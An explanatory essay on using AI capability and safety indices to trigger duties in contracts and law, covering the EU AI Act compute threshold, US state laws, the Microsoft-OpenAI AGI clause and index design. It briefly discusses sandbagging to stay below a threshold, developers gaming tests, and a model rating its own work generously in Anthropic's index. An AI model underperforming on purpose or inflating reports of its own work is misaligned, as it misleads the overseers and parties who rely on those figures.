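# Independent AI capability and safety indices in contracts and regulation

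## What it means for a duty to depend on an AI index

An index is a single published figure computed from several measurements by a stated method. Consumer price indices are familiar, while indices of artificial intelligence are newer. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models higher if they do better on harder tests. Most people use such indices to follow the field, but a contract or law can also make a duty begin, change or end when an index reaches a set value. Reaching that value can then cost someone money or change their legal position.

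Drafters have long tied duties to price indices but have barely begun to do the same with AI indices. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train, and Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership included a clause that depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but neither uses an index. Wage contracts tied to a price index are therefore a better place to start.

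### A wage that follows prices

A union and an employer agree that pay will rise with consumer prices. The index stands at 300 when they sign and at 309 a year later. The rise of 9 points is 3% of 300, so a worker on $1,000 a week now gets $1,030. The starting value matters because the same 9 points would be a 4.5% rise if the index had started at 200. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation*, a guide for people who write such clauses, gives an example in which the index rises from 229.815 to 232.945, which is 3.130 points or 1.4%.

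That raise depends first on a quantity in the world, what households pay for the things they buy. The index is a method for reducing that quantity to one figure, and the published value, 309, is the result for a particular month. The trigger is the rule in the contract that turns the published value into a consequence, which here is the raise.

A mismatch can arise at any step between what a contract is meant to track and the index it uses. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends its national index over its city indexes, even for workers in a city where rents are rising faster than the national average. Its city samples are small, so the city indexes have more sampling error and are often more volatile. A drafter who follows this advice gets a steadier index that tracks these workers' costs less closely.

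A vaguely worded trigger can also cause disputes. Crawford and Stewart, in *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index*, warn that many contracts name only "the Consumer Price Index", although the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes thousands of such indexes each month. One covers all urban consumers, who make up over 90% of the US population, and another covers households that live mainly on clerical or hourly wages, about 30%. The two move alike over the long run but can differ over short periods, which is enough for the parties to disagree about what is owed. The bureau therefore advises them to specify the exact series, the base payment, the starting period for measuring the change, how often the payment adjusts and the formula, along with any cap or floor. They should also agree beforehand on what happens after a major revision.

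The employer owes the duty here, and the workers benefit from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is the administrator, the body that sets the index's method, computes the index and publishes it. The Bureau neither encourages nor discourages clauses that use the index, and it will not write their wording or mediate disputes. The measured party, whose performance the index reports, is hard to identify in a wage contract because a great many shops and landlords set the prices. Hardly any of them care what this employer pays, and the employer cannot shift the national figure unless it is enormous.

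### An audit that follows a capability index

Suppose, similarly, that a bank licenses an AI model from a developer, and the contract requires the developer to pay for an outside security audit once the model scores above 160 on a named capability index. The threshold, the score above which the trigger operates, is 160.

| | Wage contract | Audit contract |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity in the world | What households pay | How well the model performs tasks |
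| Index | A consumer price index | A capability index |
| Published value | 309, up from 300 | 161 |
| Trigger | Pay rises by the percentage change | The duty begins above 160 |
| Consequence | A 3% raise | An outside audit |
| Administrator | A government statistical agency | A research organisation |
| Measured party | Sellers across the country | The developer |
| Owes the duty | The employer | The developer |
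| Benefits | The workers | The bank |

The developer builds the model that the administrator measures, and it also bears the duty if the model scores high. Nobody in the wage contract is in that position. A drafter can avoid the overlap, for example by requiring the bank to retrain its staff once any model on the market passes 160. But a regulator who worries about powerful models will usually want the duty to fall on the companies that build them.

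The administrator of an index may never have asked for it to be used this way. Financial law already has rules for this situation. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), which covers indices in finance, a published index becomes a "benchmark" once the amount payable under a financial instrument or a credit agreement depends on it, even if the index itself hasn't changed. (AI researchers use the same word for a test.) The rules exempt providers who did not know of the use and could not reasonably have known, as well as public authorities that produce inflation figures for policy purposes.

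The bank's audit clause would fall outside these definitions, since no payment under a financial instrument or a loan depends on the index. Even so, a research group that publishes a capability index out of scientific interest could face the same predicament and one day learn that strangers' contracts depend on its next update. The European Union also defines a contributor as anyone who supplies an administrator with data that it could not readily get elsewhere. A developer that ran the index's tests on its own model and submitted the scores would be in much the same position as the banks that supplied data for LIBOR, the interest-rate benchmark that some of them rigged.

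The two contracts also differ in how an error in the index affects them. In the wage contract, an error of one point changes pay by about a third of one percent. In the audit contract, an error of one point has no effect when the model scores 140, but near 160 it can eliminate the audit entirely. Drafters could try to make the effect more gradual by scaling the duty to the index, but capability scales are poorly suited to percentages. Epoch AI describes a single value of its index as "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each test. A rise from 150 to 165 does not make a model 10% more capable in any sense that a contract could use.

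How much error should the parties expect? Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI tests, write a published score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the true quality that nobody observes, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the test, meaning how well its questions still separate the best systems. As B falls, the noise in the score grows.

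In a hypothetical contract that requires an audit when a model's published value is above 160, suppose the index has no bias and its noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. A model whose true value is 158 then has about a one in six chance of being published above 160, and a model at 162 has about the same chance of being published below it. Errors of that size hardly matter to a researcher plotting several years of progress across dozens of models, because they largely cancel out. But the contract relies on a single value for each model, so the developer of the 158 model must pay for an audit it did not owe if that value happens to be above 160. A figure accurate enough for research may therefore be too rough for a contract, even when everyone acts in good faith.

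Noise at least errs in both directions. The bias term is more worrying, because people with an interest in the result can supply it.

### Who wants the figure high and who wants it low

A capability index measures how well AI systems perform tasks, and a safety index measures how well a system or its developer limits harm. An input threshold is a limit on what goes into a system or a company, such as training compute or annual revenue, and does not measure what the system can do. Input thresholds are comparatively easy to apply because developers can find their compute and revenue in their own records. But a developer who learns to get more ability out of the same compute can build a stronger model while staying under the limit.

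Whether a developer wants a high score on a capability index depends on what follows from the score. A high score helps attract customers, but the audit clause gives the developer a reason to want 159. If the audit costs $2 million and a score above 160 brings in $50 million of sales, the developer will gladly accept the audit. If the clause requires a six-month delay before release instead, the developer may prefer the lower score. A company could also try for both by advertising strong results on other tests while keeping its score on the named index modest. Researchers call it sandbagging when a system deliberately scores below its true ability. The bank hopes for 161, because it then gets an audit at the developer's expense.

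Nearly every developer always wants a high safety score, because customers and regulators reward it and an insurer would too. This is better for encouraging honest improvement than the conflicting incentives around capability scores, but arguably worse for accuracy. A developer will complain about an inflated capability score if it triggers a duty, but has no reason to report an inflated safety score, even though it is best placed to spot the mistake. Rivals might report it, but they seldom see the evidence.

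A law could use a capability index to trigger audits and a safety index to make them less frequent. The developer would then want a low capability value and a high safety value, and if one administrator published both indices, the developer would contact it about both.

In Esposito and Zhang's formal model of this pressure, a firm's reward depends on its score, and the firm can spend effort on influencing which questions count and how heavily. The return on that effort rises with the stakes attached to the score and with how open the design process is to private influence. It can be enough for the firm to have a say in which capabilities the test includes, which failures it leaves out, and when old questions are retired, without anyone tampering with the weights.

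In the paper's model, firms push for the subjects they are good at because higher scores are rewarded. If a duty applies to high scores, the reward drops at the threshold, and by the same reasoning firms would push for questions that their own AI models fail. The paper suggests the direction of the pressure, but both results follow from its assumptions, and it does not measure how much influence firms actually exert. Its data come from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work, and concern what those experts earn.

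### What Goodhart and Campbell observed

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, though people usually quote it in words he did not use. He describes its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began to use monetary targets. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

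Goodhart meant the remark as a joke, and by his own account he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of his conference paper, is about the narrower subject of Britain's "troublesome and at times unhappy" experience with the policy it adopted in 1971. Part of what he saw also has more ordinary explanations. The oil shock and a property boom and bust happened in the same years. And if officials choose the measure with the best past record from several, some of that record was probably luck, and the measure will look worse afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour.

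Somewhat firmer evidence came later, from a 1985 comparison of developed economies by Andersen, cited in the Reserve Bank of Australia paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*. It found that the targeted measure in each country related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. A lawmaker who chose the AI index with the best record so far of tracking useful ability would be doing much the same thing as the central banks, and should expect some of the same disappointment.

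Popular versions of Goodhart's law leave out his point about the authorities. The people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, but the authorities also like to show that their targets are met, and they may let manipulation pass so they can claim success. A regulator who has based a policy on an AI index is therefore not impartial about whether the index is being manipulated. The famous wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which described a tendency and concerned a relationship between two quantities.

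The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a darker view by the mid-1970s, and stated it as two laws in a paper later reprinted as Campbell (2011). The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved could do so by not recording complaints, which distorted only the statistic. But some also distorted the justice process by offering lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to a string of old cases, probably including crimes they had not committed.

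Campbell's example from Texarkana is closer to AI. Contractors there taught schoolchildren who had fallen behind, for pay that depended on gains in test scores, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They argued, correctly, that the agreed goal was a better score on that test. A developer whose contract names an index could make the same argument after training a model on questions like those in the index's tests. Campbell thought achievement tests could work well as indicators under normal teaching but lost their value once the scores became the goal. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, as he acknowledged.

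He did name two indicators that seemed relatively immune, the census and the cost-of-living index, and he urged researchers to study why. His partial explanation for the census was that, until recently, hardly anyone had used it for political decisions. That cannot explain the cost-of-living index, which is often used in wage contracts. A more likely reason is that the shopkeepers whose prices go into the index gain nothing from a worker's raise, whereas an AI developer has a stake in its model's score and also builds the model.

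## AI measurements that trigger duties today

The triggers in force today use simpler measurements than an index. Lawmakers have mostly chosen input thresholds, Microsoft and OpenAI relied on a declaration that artificial general intelligence had been achieved, and some developers have set thresholds for themselves.

### The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act puts some general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, in a stricter class of models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

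The law allows "indicators and benchmarks" as evidence of these capabilities but names none (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). Technical standards could name some, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act*.

Article 51 sets one numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead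 would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and change the developer's legal position, even though the extra text would hardly change what the model can do.

The law is concerned with capability but uses compute as its measure, partly because developers know the amount early. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, developers plan training carefully and allocate the computing in advance. They can't test a model's capability until the model exists. A developer can also add up its operations without deciding which tasks matter or how to weight them.

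Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The duty can therefore begin before the model is finished. If the Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that nobody reported, it can designate the model as having systemic risk.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines let it support this argument with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the stricter class. Compute is therefore the first filter, and capability is considered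 when a developer disputes the result.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states that developers in this class must assess and reduce the risks of their models and report incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

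The compute figure still comes from the developer, which risks a fine if it misleads the Commission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how regulators might use chips to check compute, found that the rules it compared all relied on self-reported totals. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The letter made a similar complaint and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and evaluation results.

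### The threshold has not kept up

A fixed compute threshold gets looser or tighter as the field changes. Training compute for the leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that pace, a developer that used 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest model in late 2023 would use 64 times as much by late 2026. A model just above the threshold would have used far less compute than the most advanced models, but the law would still presume that it matched them.

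The law can cover some unremarkable models, and better training methods can cause it to miss some strong ones. If those methods cut the compute needed to a quarter, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7.5 × 10²⁴ and falls below the threshold.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It does this through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but sets no formula or date.

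Pressure to use this power has been building for over a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. The Commission was due to brief governments that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by the following April, and expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

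The 10²⁵ threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act appears to be unchanged as of late November 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, largely because of delays in preparing for other parts of the law, but the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the same figure in September. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, also mentions no change, though a short news item could easily omit one.

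Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The review seems more important than the new number, because if compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow tenfold in about 20 months and the new threshold will soon have the same problem. Leaving the old threshold alone for now is also defensible. A low threshold makes developers of weaker models file notifications and argue for exemptions, but one that is too high could leave a dangerous model without any of the extra duties until the Commission notices it.

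A definition relative to the best current models would adjust automatically as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is at most a year behind the state of the art. Such a definition would require someone to measure performance and publish the results. Researchers have proposed a capability index for Article 51.

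### Designation without the threshold

The Commission's power to designate individual models is meant for those that the compute threshold misses. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output
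- results on benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, along with the model's autonomy and access to tools
- reach among businesses
- the number of registered users

Only one of the annex's criteria is compute. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so two officials could look at the same evidence and reach different decisions. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act.

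*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power to designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The paper puts ESM3's training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. It bases its case on ESM3's reputation among researchers as a leading model for protein design, and on Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. The proposal works only if ESM3 qualifies as a general-purpose model, and a regulator could reasonably doubt that protein design is general enough.

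Lawyers also disagree about whether capability alone is enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. Article 51 requires a model to meet "any" of its conditions, which suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also present systemic risk as the Act separately defines it, which involves significant effects on the EU market. Article 52 gives this view some support because a developer can avoid the classification by showing that its capable model presents no such risk, although the burden of proof is on the developer. If the stricter reading is right, a high score on a capability index could prompt an inquiry but would not be enough to classify the model.

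The developer of a designated model must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess whether the model belongs in the class, and must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait at least another six months to ask again. Article 52 provides this route only for designated models. The training compute of a model above the compute threshold will never go down, and the article gives its developer no comparable route once the Commission has rejected the developer's arguments.

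### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The rest have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also bases duties on both compute and revenue.

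Compute is a rough guide to how powerful a model might be, while revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and a safety team. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a startup with $5 billion from investors and hardly any customers could train one of the world's strongest models and still avoid the heaviest duties. Counting affiliates' revenue at least stops a large company from avoiding those duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with little revenue.

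Only the California legislature can change the state's thresholds, by passing a new law. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends updates. This gives companies more certainty than the European system, where the Commission can act by itself unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's thresholds are also more likely to become outdated as a result.

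None of these laws requires a regulator to decide how capable a model is before the duties begin. That is probably the main reason legislators base duties on inputs. They need a rule that a company can apply to itself and a court can check.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in it. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how OpenAI's website worded the arrangement over seven years. According to Willison, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

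The charter's definition works as a statement of purpose but would be hard to apply in a dispute over billions of dollars. Suppose a system does office work better than people but cannot repair a boiler or care for a patient. Whether it meets the definition depends on two things the definition does not specify: whether "most" valuable work is measured by occupations, hours or wages, and how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can have.

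The companies seem to have tried to fix the problem privately. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, citing documents OpenAI had given investors. Under that agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This figure comes from the press, and Willison quotes it from another outlet's summary.

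A profit test sets a numerical threshold, but profit depends on much besides a system's capability. If three rivals sell equally good systems, competition could push prices so low that none of them earns $100 billion, however capable the systems are. The reported wording also concerned the ability to generate profits, so someone would have to forecast earnings.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

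OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want AGI verified, and Microsoft had a reason to want verification delayed. Because declaring AGI was up to OpenAI, it also controlled when the question came up. The panel would have been a check on this, but the announcement left out who would choose its members and what evidence they would need. The agreement also included an input threshold. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to compute limits, which the companies described only as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

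In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for determining it. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. That is a reasonable inference, but the terms Willison quotes do not explicitly end the clause or cover what became of Microsoft's research rights.

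The payments, at least, now depend on a date and a cap, which both companies can check without a panel. They no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI. If OpenAI built it in 2028, it would go on paying until 2030 or until it reached the cap.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Several AI developers have promised to take precautions when their models reach certain capabilities. These promises come closer to a capability trigger than the laws do, because they depend on what a system can do. But the developer usually chooses the threshold, carries out the measurement and decides how to respond.

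Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a test for whether there has been a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. A single good month would not count as sustained. Showing that AI caused the doubling is harder, because a company might also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, and nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without AI.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. A contract or policy could refer to this index, but Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude rates work it led too generously, the index will be too high, and an outsider without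 access to the underlying work cannot correct for that.

The index also doesn't show whether the pace has doubled, so its rise from 1% to 26% in six months, though striking, cannot by itself establish whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. If AI could instantly do 26 days of the work in a 100-day project, the project would take 74 days, making it about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to eliminate half the days to double the pace. The real effect could be smaller, since work that Claude leads still takes time and supervision, or larger, since Claude may also speed up work that people lead.

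A developer can change what a measurement triggers as well as the measurement itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so a test result that could have halted development in January might not have done so in March.

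A serious argument for Anthropic's removal of its pledge is that a company that pauses alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. Developers can also use their discretion to be stricter than the evidence requires, as OpenAI did when it applied its "High" cyber safeguards to a model as a precaution. But a bank or an insurer that had relied on Anthropic's pledge would have had no say in its removal, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI needed each other's agreement to rewrite their clause.

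## Building a capability index and setting its threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act names no benchmarks. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes an index for Article 51 that combines a model's scores on several existing tests into one figure. A regulator would compare this with the figure for a reference model. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published the study as outside expert advice, not Commission policy. The study leaves open whether a high enough figure should by itself put a model in the Act's stricter class.

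### Choosing the tests

The proposed basket has six tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a mathematics set, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can work as an agent, using tools over many steps to fix software or build machine-learning systems.

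Hobbhahn and colleagues look for tests that are widely used, cover skills the rest of the basket misses, and still separate the best models. They treat a test as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. They also suggest limits on money and labor, such as $1,000 to run a test or three days of a skilled person's time, and recommend using part of a test if the whole is too expensive.

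Smaller tests are less precise, however. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and the proposal would use 50 of them. If a model solves about half, the standard error of its score is roughly 2 percentage points on the full test and 7 on the short one. An error of that size may be acceptable for one test among six, but the short test would be a poor basis for a threshold on its own.

Developers who test their own models need access to the questions, so the proposal relies on public tests. Public questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest that the regulator could also keep some questions hidden and check whether a model does as well on them as on the public ones.

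### Turning four scores into one figure

The study's worked example leaves out the two agent tests and uses scores from 33 models on the other four. Hobbhahn and colleagues first standardise the scores, because 60% is well above average on GPQA-diamond but poor on HumanEval. For each test, they subtract the average across the 33 models and divide by a measure of how widely the scores vary. The results show how far each model is from the average on each test, in units that are comparable across tests.

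The index is the weighted combination of the four standardised scores that varies most from model to model, known as the first principal component. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the index roughly measures general ability. It accounted for 69% of the variation in the example. The index discards the other 31%, which includes any tendency of a model to be better at, say, programming than at science.

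Let M, G, L and H be a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The calculation then simplifies to:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because the models' scores on it are closest together. Once the scores are standardised, the four tests have almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each. The threshold is 0.99, the index value of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

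Suppose a new model scores 75%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four tests, in that order. The four products are 1.95, 1.64, 1.38 and 1.78, which add up to 6.75. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.50, so the model is above the threshold.

A law would need coefficients with more decimal places than the study prints. GPT-4o's scores of 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% give 0.977 with the rounded coefficients, while the study's unrounded calculation gives 0.993. A regulation that copied the printed formula and the threshold of 0.99 would therefore exclude GPT-4o, the model used to set the threshold.

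Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version of the index, a plain average of the scores. In their data, this would not change which models pass, because the same eight models are above GPT-4o, which averages 63.8%, under both methods. That is a good argument for using the average in a law, since a company can check it with a calculator and its weights stay the same when the regulator adds models to the table.

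The weights from the principal component depend on the table, including any mistakes in it. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth. Llama-2-7b, a small older model that got 8% on MMLU-Pro, is listed at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. The 73.3% figure is probably one of the few missing entries that the study filled in with estimates. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept and say a real one would have to be much more rigorous.

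### Which model sets the threshold

The choice of reference model matters far more than the weights. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the regulator had chosen o1-preview instead, the threshold would have been 2.79, and only o1-preview and o3-mini would have reached it. The invented model, at 1.50, would have fallen well short. Statistics cannot settle this choice, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the enforcement authority to decide on legal, policy and risk grounds.

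A law could state the threshold as a number or name a reference model. A number such as 0.99 has meaning only for one set of tests and one table of models. "At least as capable as GPT-4o" would still make sense after the regulator replaced a test, provided someone could run GPT-4o on the new one. Developers withdraw old models, so a law that names a reference model should require the regulator to keep access to it.

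The study suggests testing models in stages so that weaker models don't need the full set of tests. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only models that score at least 40% on the first and 45% on the second take the remaining tests. These percentages are only examples.

The second step is ambiguous because it excludes a model that scores below "40% and 45% respectively", which could mean failing either test or failing both. A model with 80% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would have an index value of 1.37, well above the index threshold, but under the first reading it would be excluded before its index was calculated. This ambiguity does little harm in a research proposal, but it could decide a court case if the wording were used in a contract or regulation.

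The tests have also aged. When the study came out in October 2025, it already described HumanEval as plausibly saturated and MMLU-Pro as close to it, and suggested o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic reference models. The leading models of late 2026 do not appear to have published scores on all four tests, so their exact values can't be calculated. But o3-mini had reached 3.11 by early 2025, and a perfect score on every test gives only 4.90. A model scoring 95% on each test would get 4.39, and one scoring 98% would get 4.70. The formula can probably still show that a current model is stronger than GPT-4o, but it has little room left to separate the leading models. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommended updating the tests and threshold every six months.

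### What a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with ageing tests differently. It puts models and tests on the same scale, so that old and new tests can overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should get 50%. This kind of equation comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

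For example, the WeirdML and ARC-AGI tests both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145.4, and WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

The equation depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every C and D would fit the data equally well. Stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match would also leave the fit unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

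A threshold is measured relative to these two models. In a contract, 150 means "as capable as GPT-5, judging by the tests Epoch AI has collected". The threshold of 160 in the bank's audit clause is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lawyer could also convert the threshold into expected test scores. For example, a model at 160 should get about 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML. The contract should name the two anchor models alongside the number, because Epoch AI says it may revisit them.

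No score on this scale means that a model is dangerous or that it can do a particular job. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which presents the method, acknowledges that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than it predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A model that was exceptional at one dangerous task and ordinary at everything else could stay below a general threshold, so a law about cyberattacks or biological weapons would also need a test of that specific ability.

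A developer also can't work out its model's value itself, as it could with the Joint Research Centre formula. Epoch AI estimates all the models and tests together, so a model's value depends partly on results for other companies' models. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so an exceptionally strong model could get above 90% on nearly everything and have no value until harder tests were available. Anyone drafting a duty that begins at 160 should therefore also specify what happens to a model that is too strong to measure.

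### What a time horizon means

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures capability in human working time, which is easier to explain to a judge. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR builds this measure. METR has 228 tasks, broadly in software engineering, each with a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Several engineers usually try each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it could not get valid times this way.

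METR then runs each AI system on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and METR estimates a and b for each system. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is the time at which b × log₂(t) equals a. For a hypothetical system with a = 5 and b = 0.5, log₂(t) is 10, which gives a horizon of 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours.

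The same system would complete 80% of tasks only if they took people about two and a half hours. A clause that refers to "tasks of 12 hours" without giving a success rate might or might not cover this system, depending on which rate the parties meant.

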